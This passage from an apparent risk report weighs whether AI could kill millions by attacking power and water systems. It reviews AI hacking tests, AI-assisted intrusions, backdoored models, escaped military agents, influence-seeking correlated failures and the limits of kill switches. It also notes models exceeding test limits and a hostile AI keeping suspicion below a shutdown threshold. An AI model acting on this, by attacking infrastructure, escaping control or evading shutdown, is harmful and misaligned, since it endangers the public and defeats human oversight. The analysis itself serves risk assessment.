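In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published *Business Blackout*, a scenario in which malicious software damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. In one version, half of the supply returns within three days, but restoring 90% takes three weeks. Direct losses are $130 billion, and the American economy loses a total of $544 billion over five years.

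These sums are large but believable. According to FERC and NERC, analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the Texas outages cost $80 billion to $130 billion. That is about as much as the direct losses in the Lloyd's scenario, yet at most several hundred people died in Texas, so financial losses are a poor guide to the number of deaths.

The scenario's timetable allows a rough estimate of deaths. If the share of people without power falls steadily from 100% to 50% over the first three days, and then to 10% by day 21, the average person has no power for

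3 × 0.75 + 18 × 0.30 ≈ 7.7 days

A blackout affecting 93 million people would amount to about 710 million person-days without power. At one death per 100,000 person-days, about 7,000 people would die, more than twice as many as died in Puerto Rico. It would take about 1,400 such blackouts to kill ten million people.

The attack is the least certain part of the scenario. The 50 generators supply 18,000 MW, about a tenth of the region's capacity, and grids often survive losses of that size. ERCOT avoided a total collapse with far more of its generation offline, although its operators had known for about a week that severe cold was coming. An attacker would probably need to strike without warning, when demand was high and little generation was in reserve.

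Damaging so many machines would also be difficult. In the Aurora test of 2007, engineers turned off a generator's protective equipment before wrecking the generator, and security specialists disagree about whether the same attack would work on one in normal service. An attacker would have to break into many plants and defeat the protection at each one. AI could help by studying all the plants at the same time.

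An attack might also cause a long outage with much less damage. If a few generators broke for no clear reason, operators might leave others switched off for fear of losing those too. That would prolong the blackout, though it might be the right decision. This scenario is more plausible than one in which an attack wrecks 50 generators, but the outage would last only until engineers found the cause or decided they could safely restart.

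### Could a year without power kill most Americans?

A much larger estimate, often cited in arguments about the grid, is that up to 90% of Americans would die if the country went without electricity for a year. The figure goes back to a July 2008 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee, where William Graham was a witness. Graham chaired a commission on electromagnetic pulse (EMP), the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electrical equipment across a wide area.

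Representative Roscoe Bartlett had read the manuscript of William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack disables the country's infrastructure and 90% of the population is dead a year later. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was in the correct range, but added that nobody had any experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million people. He reasoned that a mostly rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, or 10% of the population. In 2017 Graham and Peter Pry, of the commission's staff, gave Congress the 90% figure again.

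The rural comparison is weak evidence of how many people would die. The United States had about 30 million people in 1860, but its land could have fed more. India had more than 300 million people in 1947, on about a third of the area and with very little electricity. But Americans in 1860 and Indians in 1947 had working animals, hand tools and the skills to use them, and most of them lived close to their food. Modern Americans would have to change their whole way of life within weeks, so the number of people a settled rural economy can support is a poor guide to how many would survive the change.

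Observed death rates give a much lower figure. A year without power for 340 million Americans is 124 billion person-days, which at one death per 100,000 person-days would mean about 1.2 million deaths. This is probably far too low, because New York, Spain and Puerto Rico all had outside help. Ships and aircraft brought Puerto Rico fuel, food and bottled water for months. If the entire United States had no power, it would struggle to refine fuel, pump water or move food, and no other country could make up the whole shortfall.

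Ten million deaths would require a rate about eight times the observed one. That seems quite possible if the power stayed off everywhere for a year, so such a blackout could well be a catastrophe, even though there is no good evidence for the 90% figure.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the blackout would last a year. Graham was talking about EMP, which could damage equipment across much of the country at once. A computer attack would probably leave most power stations and lines intact, and engineers would start reconnecting them within days. Even if replacing large transformers took a year or more, operators could ration power from the rest of the grid, and a few hours a day would prevent many of the predicted deaths. An attacker would have to keep defeating repairs to leave the whole country without power for a year.

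### What else would have to fail

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that every step from a disruption to the end of humanity or its civilisation needs its own evidence. They accept that failures can cascade, citing Buldyrev and colleagues' model, but point out that the model does not establish a route to extinction.

A failure that has begun to spread will keep spreading only if intervention fails. People can usually limit the damage if a warning reaches someone who can act on it in time. ERCOT's operators were able to act in time in 2021, with only minutes to spare. Optus, the Australian phone company, had 13 hours in 2025, but its customers' warnings did not reach anyone who acted on them. An attack that also disabled communications could deliberately stop warnings from getting through.

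People adapt to a blackout by rationing what they have, moving to places that still have power, and finding other sources of water. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people live in many different places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. For a blackout to cause extinction, adaptation would also have to fail everywhere, including in villages that have never had reliable electricity. Infrastructure attacks are therefore unlikely to cause extinction unless they set off something that reaches those villages too, such as nuclear war.

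Finally, recovery would have to be impossible, not just slow. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that a society never will. They express the role of recovery as an equation:

chance of an existential catastrophe that follows a lesser one = chance of the lesser catastrophe × (1 − Q)

Q is the chance that humanity survives the lesser catastrophe, keeps or rebuilds enough of its civilisation, and keeps real influence over its future. With invented values of 2% for the chance of a catastrophe and 99% for Q, the result is 2% × 1% = 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either number. They add a separate term for routes that involve no such catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence to AI systems.

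The safeguards at each step may share a weakness. Emergency managers, repair crews and aid agencies might all use the same phone network, so its loss could hinder intervention, adaptation and recovery together. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore think that the number of safeguards matters less than what each one relies on. Their framework is useful for finding missing steps in an argument, but it can't show how likely each step is.

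### Many attacks at once

Ten million deaths would be about 3,400 times the largest toll among the blackouts above, Puerto Rico's 2,975. At one death per 100,000 person-days, killing that many would require 2.7 billion people, a third of humanity, to go without power for a year. Even at the death rate in the Phoenix simulation, a blackout would have to affect 1.25 billion people during extreme heat to kill ten million.

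Simultaneous attacks could raise the death rate by cutting off outside help. Spain restarted its grid with electricity from France and Morocco, and the grids next to Texas relied on imports from further east. If those neighbours had lost power too, the outages would have lasted longer, and all the affected regions would have competed for the same crews, generators and fuel. At ten times the usual rate, 270 million people would have to lose power for a year for ten million to die. That is fewer people than live in the United States, but about 80 times the population of Puerto Rico.

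If repeated attacks each came before people had refilled their reserves, as in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating damage, several short outages could do almost as much harm as a long one. But defenders also learn from each attack, and can close the route the attacker used, disconnect equipment from the network and run more of it by hand. Ukraine's engineers have mostly kept some power flowing through years of missile and drone strikes, which do far more physical damage than any known cyberattack.

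A hostile AI would therefore have to find new ways into these systems at least as fast as defenders closed the old ones, in many countries, for months. If it could do that, the combined loss of power, water and communications might kill ten million people, most of them probably through hunger and disease. The death toll might reach that level sooner if the disruption started a war or coincided with a pandemic. The outages in Texas, Spain and Puerto Rico provide no evidence about such combinations.

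In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against judging future risks only by what has already happened, a habit they call the Lucretius problem. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios of disasters that have never occurred, and that insurers then independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They expect this to correct excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because a detailed scenario exposes implausible steps. For a year-long blackout, the writers would have to explain what keeps the power off after the first few weeks, which Graham did not do in his answer to Congress.

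## Can AI systems attack infrastructure now?

To keep a whole country's power off for months, an attacker would have to break into many different systems and get back in whenever engineers repaired them. AI could do much of this work. In tests published in 2026, the best models planned attacks on industrial plants, took over simulated company networks and moved equipment in a laboratory. Hackers already use AI in real intrusions. But as of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that an AI system has damaged a power station or waterworks, or cut off anyone's supply.

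### Plans for attacks

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The models received information about a possible target and had to work out the steps to reach a given goal. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests were attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts.

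The other models did far worse. Three that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, managed 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't easily find out why an open-weight model beat those three. Some models may have refused to help with an attack, in which case their low scores reflect their safeguards more than their ability.

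The tests covered planning but not execution, and a plan can fail when somebody tries it. If a plan has ten steps and each independently has a 90% chance of working at the real plant, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An AI could retry a failed step, but the failure might already have set off an alarm. A real attacker would also have to collect the information that Frenos gave the models. Frenos sells security testing to industrial companies, so it benefits if they are worried. On the other hand, it used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools would have raised the scores.

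A separate report found that Anthropic's model Claude could help attackers develop strategies against the PLCs that water utilities use, according to *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026). This is also evidence that AI can help with an attack, not that an AI has carried one out.

### Simulated networks and laboratory equipment

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system, and a complete attack on it takes seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest completed only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and no model completed more than three. A few months later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous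 AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This assumes that failures have no consequences, which was true in Cooling Tower because nobody was defending it. At a real plant, the first failed attempt might lead the staff to disconnect the control network.

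Newer models would probably do better on Cooling Tower. AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then exceeded both trends. They completed almost all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their limits properly.

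In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its builders gave it much stronger security and did not deliberately leave a way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models received only the goal and worked out how to reach it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. At that price, 450 runs, one for each large American water system, would cost about $76,000.

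Zero Energy is an office network with no pumps or circuit breakers, but attackers can often reach control equipment through an office network. A well-run company would be harder to break into than Zero Energy. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and no security staff or defensive AI responded to the intrusion. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

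Booz Allen, an American contractor that sells cybersecurity, has come closer to testing physical damage. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) had already concluded that a leading model could carry out a whole intrusion by itself. The company then gave AI models access to an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one test, a model started from a compromised device at the edge of the network and reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

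These results are much better than the 3 out of 10 on Cooling Tower, perhaps because the models were newer or the laboratory was easier. They are good evidence that a model can navigate unfamiliar industrial equipment and send it commands that work. Wrecking a machine is usually harder than making it move, because the attacker also has to defeat its protective devices, as the engineers did in the Aurora test.

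Developers of the most capable models can monitor their users and ban those who attack others. Nobody can monitor or ban people who run an open-weight model on a private computer, and they can remove its safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, anyone may be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. AISI is uncertain whether it will, because the newest closed models had improved unusually fast.

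### AI in real attacks

Human attackers already use AI at every stage of their work. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that their users had collectively used AI for everything from researching targets to producing the final effects of an attack. The company chose accounts it knew a lot about, so the sample may not be typical. The study also covers hacking in general, most of which doesn't involve power or water.

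On 19 August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other American agencies warned of an "active threat" to PLCs made by the German company Siemens. Unidentified hackers were using AI to write attack scripts, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies said that AI had dramatically reduced the skill and time needed to write them. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign of reconnaissance and preparation. The advisory lists disruption and equipment damage as possible consequences, but Greig reports no case of either.

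A more autonomous campaign took place in early July. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), an article on a Chinese computing news site, describes twelve waves of attacks by a system built from open-source AI agents, with up to eight agents dividing the work. The agents broke into government websites and email, a nuclear safety regulator, technology suppliers and at least seven energy companies, and stole data and passwords. The article relies on foreign press reports and doesn't name the country or the companies, so its details are less certain than those in the August advisory. It doesn't report that the agents reached any control equipment.

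The lack of damage so far is only mildly reassuring. The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 had prepared for about six months. Only five months have passed since the July intrusions, and whoever ran them may still have passwords that work. However, spies steal far more passwords than they use for sabotage, so most such thefts probably don't lead to a blackout.

### Going beyond instructions

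People chose the targets in all of these tests and attacks. An AI could also become hostile because of its own objectives, but there is much less evidence for this. The closest evidence comes from AISI and OpenAI, which have both reported that models sometimes went beyond the limits of a test.

Such conduct still falls well short of hostility. A model told to break into a simulated network may treat the edge of the test as another obstacle. It would then be pursuing its testers' goal too broadly, and harming outsiders would not advance that goal. The evidence of hostility would be stronger if a model caused damage that its task didn't require, hid what it had done, or continued after people told it to stop. Even then, investigators would have to rule out a misunderstanding.

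If a model mistook a real pumping station for part of an exercise and switched off the pumps, that would be an accident rather than a hostile act. But the same failure to stay within limits would make a deliberate attack more dangerous, because the people who ordered the attack might not be able to confine it to their chosen target.

### Military agents that nobody can call off

Dubber and Lazar argue that governments will build AI agents for this kind of attack. States already threaten one another's electricity, fuel and water, because the prospect of civilian suffering gives them leverage. A small country that can't afford nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate by itself if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. The Soviet Perimeter system had a similar purpose but left the last step to officers in a bunker. Dubber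 and Lazar expect competition to push states into using such agents before testing them properly.

A state might build a hostile AI agent to attack people's services and then lose control of it during an operation, or the agent might escape while still in development. If it had copied itself to computers in many countries, defenders would have to find every copy and could never be sure they had. Once the agent was out of control, nobody could end the attack, even after the state had made peace with its enemy.

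Dubber and Lazar knew of no such agent when they wrote this in 2025. They thought such an agent would be weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network. The models that solved Zero Energy made many of these decisions themselves, so this is less of an obstacle than it was. Researchers at the University of Toronto have also built a worm around an open-weight model from 2025. According to CBINEWS, it found flaws in a test company network by itself and spread from one machine to the next.

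One objection is that an unsupervised agent would soon break down when something unexpected happened. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can interpret a computer network more easily than a battlefield, because every message has standard labels. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms of 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage without being able to adapt. The point about labels holds better for office networks than for industrial plants, where a message to an old PLC may contain little more than a number, with nothing to indicate whether it is a tank level or a motor temperature.

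Dubber and Lazar also doubt that defenders would notice a large model copying itself, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without being detected in time. But a running model is harder to hide than a stored one. The most capable models need many specialised chips, which a water company doesn't have. Most working copies would therefore have to run in data centres, whose owners have good reason to track who is using their chips. A weaker model could run in more places but would be worse at attacking.

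Dubber and Lazar think that states could easily cheat on a treaty banning these agents, and that inspection would be nearly impossible. If a state showed inspectors the software flaws it had discovered, those flaws would become useless to it. Nuclear treaties are easier to enforce partly because bomb material is scarce and hard to copy.

Dubber and Lazar call all this a catastrophic risk, but their threshold is much lower than the ten million deaths used in this report. They put the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which killed roughly 230,000 people, at the lower end of the catastrophic scale. An agent could therefore cause a catastrophe by their definition while killing only about a fortieth as many people as this report's definition requires.

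Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA and US Cyber Command, suggests in Axios' *The Big One* that a state that had broken into systems critical to food and water might accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. The agent wouldn't need to copy itself around the world, and the state might have sent it only to gather information. Part of this scenario has already happened, as hackers linked to the Chinese government have gained access to American infrastructure.

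Nakasone also points out that a state that deliberately attacked the United States would have to expect retaliation, and not only through computers. This is partly why the former officials and experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a planned attack. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because using up the best tools on everything would make no sense. This is a good reason to doubt that a government would order attacks on every grid and waterworks at once, but a weaker reason to think that an AI agent would hold back once its government had lost control of it.

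### What still stands in the way

Every plant is different, and an intruder who doesn't know what a valve does can't do much with it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that a shortage of this knowledge has limited physical attacks, and that AI can now supply some of it. In one case, an AI model pointed an intruder towards an industrial gateway, a device that relays traffic to the control equipment. The attack on the gateway failed, and the security company Dragos found no evidence that the intruder saw anything behind it. But the model had identified the relevant device, which the developers of ZionSiphon, an earlier piece of malicious software, could not do on their own.

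Security specialists disagree about how difficult these attacks still are. Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the August reconnaissance was the first half of an attack and that the second half "is cheap once the first half is done". This is probably true of switching a plant off. Doing lasting damage takes knowledge of the particular site, such as which protective devices work and how quickly a pump overheats. An AI could learn much of this from stolen documents, such as the files leaked from Micro-Comm, far faster than a person could. But drawings go out of date, and the attacker may get only one chance before engineers disconnect the machine. AI will therefore probably make short outages easier to cause well before it does the same for long ones.

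An AI can't reach a control network that is physically isolated from the outside without help from a person or a device that someone carries in. Stuxnet probably got into an isolated Iranian plant on a USB drive, but its makers had prepared its instructions in advance. A large AI model would not fit on a PLC, and without a connection it couldn't direct the attack from elsewhere or adapt when something went wrong. Isolation would therefore take away much of the advantage that AI gives an attacker. However, many owners wrongly believe their equipment is isolated. Proctor notes that most of those with exposed PLCs don't know about the connection, because an outside supplier made it.

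Defenders can use AI as well. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that Booz Allen's countermeasures reduced the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in testing. If an AI attacked 450 water systems with a 90% chance of success at each, it would break into about 405, and a 95% reduction would cut that to about 20. However, Booz Allen sells the defences it tested, and attackers would look for ways around them.

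Experience with real infrastructure is still limited. Anthropic has worked with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory whose physical test equipment allows more realistic trials. In Britain, *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the use of advanced models to defend government computer systems, which are easier to update than infrastructure such as pumping stations. In August 2026 Ryan Whelan, who leads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, said that groups of AI agents able to defend networks by themselves might be more than a year away. He expected attackers to have such groups first, because attackers don't mind breaking things (quoted by CBINEWS).

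## What changes when AI runs infrastructure, and can it be switched off?

An AI that a utility has installed to help run a plant starts with the passwords, the drawings and years of operating data, whereas an outside attacker has to get past firewalls and then learn how the plant works. As of December 2026, such systems mostly forecast and advise, but some companies have begun to let them operate equipment. As an AI takes on more of the work, it could do more harm if it were hostile, and people would lose more by switching it off.

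### Forecasts, advice and control

In the invented town with the water tower, a forecasting program might predict that people will use more water on a hot afternoon. An advisory program would suggest raising the tower's upper set point to seven metres and leave the operator to do it. A controlling program would send the new number to the PLC itself. PLCs and protective relays already run plenty of equipment by fixed rules, without people or AI.

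Energy companies have used AI for decades (Kroposki, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, 2025). ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses it to improve forecasts and to give control room staff recommendations in real time (ERCOT, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025).

California's grid operator, CAISO, has gone a little further, using AI to help check the requests it must review to take power stations or lines out of service for maintenance. When testing began, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the system would only advise and operators would make the final decision. The system is now in daily use, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day from much of the western United States, which take staff about 40 hours to review. Each night, the AI analyses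 the next day's 500 or so requests in under eight minutes and flags problems before staff arrive. Khuhro works for OATI, which built and sells the system, so this isn't an independent account of how well it works.

Water companies mostly use AI to find leaks, forecast demand and inspect pipes. Phone companies let software adjust antennas and turn off spare radio channels at night, and mistakes in these tasks usually do little harm. In 2018, Google gave an AI direct control of the cooling in some of its data centres, after two years of using it only to advise staff. Staff could take over at any time, and ordinary control software rejected commands outside fixed limits.

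Lee (2026), chief executive of the security company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that early adopters in electricity and manufacturing are moving AI into the control loop, and that some companies are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee doesn't say how many sites are involved, and Dragos sells security for such sites. There may also be more enthusiasm for AI than actual use. *Cognito Workbook 2026*, a guide for grid operators by Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), cites a finding that only 5% of AI pilot projects across all sectors deliver lasting value.

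In defence, AI's advice can lead to deaths within minutes. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the American advocacy group ARI, describes how the US military used AI tools for real-time targeting in its operations against Iran. The Pentagon has also made Palantir's AI-based Maven Smart System a permanent programme that may eventually spread through all its command systems. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Even when AI only suggests targets and does not fire at them, an officer with hundreds of suggestions and little time may not examine each one.

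In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to running the American grid and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems that they still have. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. "Essential" seems too strong for most of the uses that operators describe in 2026. CAISO's staff, for example, could go back to reviewing requests by hand. The comparison with the 1990s is more convincing, because utilities did not depend on the internet at first either.

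### An AI with its own password

An AI that controls a plant already has access to its systems, so many defences against intruders don't apply to it. Security software looks for unusual logins and unfamiliar programs, but this AI logs in every day and sends commands as part of normal operation. At Maroochy, where a former contractor spilled sewage by sending false commands, engineers spent weeks looking for faulty equipment. Engineers might take longer to suspect an AI that they had installed and that usually worked well.

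Such an AI could become hostile because its training gave it objectives that nobody intended, or because somebody tampered with it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe how an adversary can corrupt a model's training data or plant a hidden trigger in it. The model appears to work normally until something sets off the trigger. The adversary might do this at the company that makes the model, without touching the utility's network.

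A program that only gives advice can also do harm, by leaving something out. Suppose the AI flags 20 of the next day's 500 requests, and staff check those and approve the rest. If two of the unflagged requests remove lines that back each other up, the grid may start the day unable to survive the loss of a third line. Staff could check the other 480 requests too, but at CAISO's old pace of 40 hours for 700 requests, that would take about 27 hours and use up most of the time the AI had saved. Something similar happened at Rogers, the Canadian phone company, where an algorithm lowered the risk rating of a network change and staff then skipped the laboratory test.

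Khuhro reports that experts at a 2026 conference recommended comparing an AI's results with those of older methods to see whether it misses critical events. They also noted that an AI can rerun standard engineering calculations to check its own recommendations. Such a check is useful against unintentional errors, but it would do little against a hostile AI that chose which calculations to run and what data to use.

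Mistakes are still the more familiar danger. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in seven countries, warns that models can drift, becoming less accurate as a plant changes. A model that learned how a town's pumps behave when new may misjudge them after ten years of wear. The guidance also warns that AI could bypass a plant's safety procedures.

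An authorised AI can do only what the equipment physically allows. A chemical pump still has a top speed, and a mechanical device inside a transformer will still react to gas in the tank. But the AI does not have to break in and learn its way around the system, which took the attackers in Ukraine six months.

### One model, many operators

Only a handful of companies make the most capable models, and ARI warns that a flaw in one model can pass into everything other companies build on it. Suppose 100 utilities each use an AI that has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, one utility has a failure each year on average, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same model and the 1% comes from a shared flaw, they all fail together about once in 100 years and have no failures in the other years.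 The average number of failures is the same, but when all the utilities fail at once, none has repair crews to spare for the others.

Real utilities would fall between these cases, because each gives a model different data, instructions and equipment. Some may run a model on their own computers, as the experts at the conference suggested for companies that can't accept an outside connection. That protects a utility if the developer's servers stop, but not if the model has a flaw, because the utility's copy has the same flaw.

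In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how a shared failure of this kind might become permanent. Developers train AI by keeping the systems that perform well. A system that sought influence for itself might perform very well, because pleasing people is a good way to gain influence, so training might not remove it. As long as people could recover from misbehaviour, they would shut down or retrain any system that misbehaved, which would give an influence-seeking system reason to behave.

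Christiano argues that this reason disappears once people have automated so much that they could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. The failure would probably begin during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when society is already weak. A few systems would stop behaving as intended, making the emergency worse. Other systems would then have less reason to keep cooperating.

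The systems could do this without planning it together. In the version of Sotala's model used earlier in this report, an AI turns on people if it estimates its chance of success at more than 30%. Suppose every copy of an AI normally estimates that chance at 5%, but raises it to 40% once a war has brought down half the grid. All the copies would cross the threshold on the same day, because they are identical and responding to the same events.

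Christiano's account is an informal story, and its weakest step is the claim that training would produce many systems that seek influence. A more practical objection is that small failures would come first and warn people. Christiano replies that people may become so good at fixing small failures that they never have a medium-sized one, and so never get a warning serious enough to justify expensive precautions. Manheim has a similar worry about systems that fail too rarely. Christiano's reply is hard to test in advance, but in 2026 people can still run almost all infrastructure without AI, which is a long way from the point he describes.

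### Can people still do the work?

Langewiesche concluded that automation leaves pilots out of practice for the emergencies in which they most need their skills. The same may be true of control room operators. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had made much the same argument about industrial operators in 1983.

There are no good measurements of how AI affects skill in power or water control rooms, so the best evidence comes from other fields. A study published in 2025 followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It included only examinations the doctors did without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of six percentage points (likely range about 1.6 to 10.5).

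This is a fall of about a fifth within months, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed, and the clinics became busier over the same period. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from starting a pump. The doctors kept doing examinations throughout, whereas a water operator might go five years without running the plant by hand and lose much more skill, though operating a valve may be easier to relearn.

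An earlier study of pilots is in some ways closer to control room work. In 2014 a team led by Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If the same is true of grid operators, they might remember how to close a circuit breaker but struggle to decide which to close first. That would be serious during a black start, when one wrong connection can shut down an island of power.

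Even a modest loss of skill can matter if reserves are small. In the invented town, crews working by hand could deliver 80% of the normal water supply, and the tower, which holds one day's supply, exactly covered the shortfall in a five-day outage. If the crews became a fifth less effective, they would deliver 64%, and the shortfall over five days would be 1.8 days' supply. Even with the tower's water, the town's 50,000 people would be short by 0.8 days' supply, or 40,000 person-days of water.

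Practice can restore a crew's rusty manual skills, but only if the company still employs the crew. Lee suggests that companies ask whether they could work manually if an AI supplier went out of business overnight. By answering that, they would also learn how much switching off a hostile AI would disrupt their work, and managers may find a supplier's bankruptcy easier to take seriously than a hostile AI.

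### Keeping the AI within limits

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI in infrastructure should have "bounded autonomy", which means that it acts alone only within limits that people set. Their reason is that AI learns from past data and copes best with situations that resemble them. Cascading failures and crises often don't. In a situation it has never met, an AI may do nothing, repeat an earlier response that no longer fits, or behave erratically. They suggest four levels of human involvement:

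| Level | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Steady operation and planning repairs |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action first | Restoring or rearranging a service |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules | Large failures and other crises |

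One plant could use several levels of automation at once and change between them. The European Union's AI Act allows this, including full automation, but if an AI's failure could endanger people or seriously disrupt water, gas, heating or electricity, competent people must be able to oversee it. Where relevant, the AI must also have built-in limits that it can't override.

The argument rests on earlier research, not new experiments. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that people also make worse decisions in a crisis, because of stress and too much information. A person who can interrupt the AI protects the public only if they notice the problem in time. FirstEnergy's operators had most of an hour in 2003 and didn't notice, while the final collapse in Spain took less than 90 seconds. People therefore have the least chance of stopping a hostile AI in the tasks that most need full automation.

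Limits that don't depend on a person's attention work better there. Sharma and Pursiainen cite international standards work on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety devices that use no AI. In the invented town, for example, a separate controller with no network connection could keep the water level in the tower between three and seven metres whatever the AI commanded, so the AI could waste electricity but couldn't empty the tower.

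However, local limits don't prevent harm from many small actions at once. Suppose one model runs 1,000 grid batteries. If they all switched at once from supplying 5 MW each to absorbing 5 MW each, the grid would lose 10,000 MW, more than three times the sudden loss that continental Europe keeps fast reserves for, even though each battery stayed within its own limits. Someone would also have to limit the total equipment one model may control, and no battery owner can see that total.

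### Stopping the AI without stopping the service

Stopping an AI at a single plant is usually simple. If it only gives advice, staff can ignore it, though they may lose some time. If it adjusts set points, staff can disconnect it, and the PLCs will usually keep using the last set points they received. Staff would need to check those set points before disconnecting the AI, in case it had chosen them to do damage. If the AI has replaced the older controls, disconnecting it stops the service until somebody can run the plant another way.

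Officials would often have to decide before they were sure that the AI was hostile. They lose less on average by switching it off if

chance that it is hostile × harm if it stays on > harm from switching it off

Suppose a hostile AI's attack would deprive a city of 8 million person-days of water, and switching the AI off would prevent it. If practised crews can take over quickly, the shutdown might deprive the city of only 200,000 person-days, and officials should switch the AI off if they think there is more than a 2.5% chance that it is hostile. If nobody can run the pumps by hand, the shutdown might deprive the city of 4 million, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Dependence therefore protects a hostile AI, which could do a good deal of harm as long as it kept officials' estimate of that chance below 50%.

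A model that many utilities share is even harder to stop. If its developer switched it off everywhere, every utility that relied on it would lose it at the same time, including those where it was working well. The developer or a government might hesitate for that reason.

A model that has spread beyond its developer's control may have no off switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), powerful AI runs across many computers, so it can't be shut off at a single point. Companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the AI's agents and shut down the computers they need. Researchers don't yet know whether these would work against an AI designed to evade them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that authorities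 can't inspect or shut down AI hardware unless they know where it is.

### The AI's own needs

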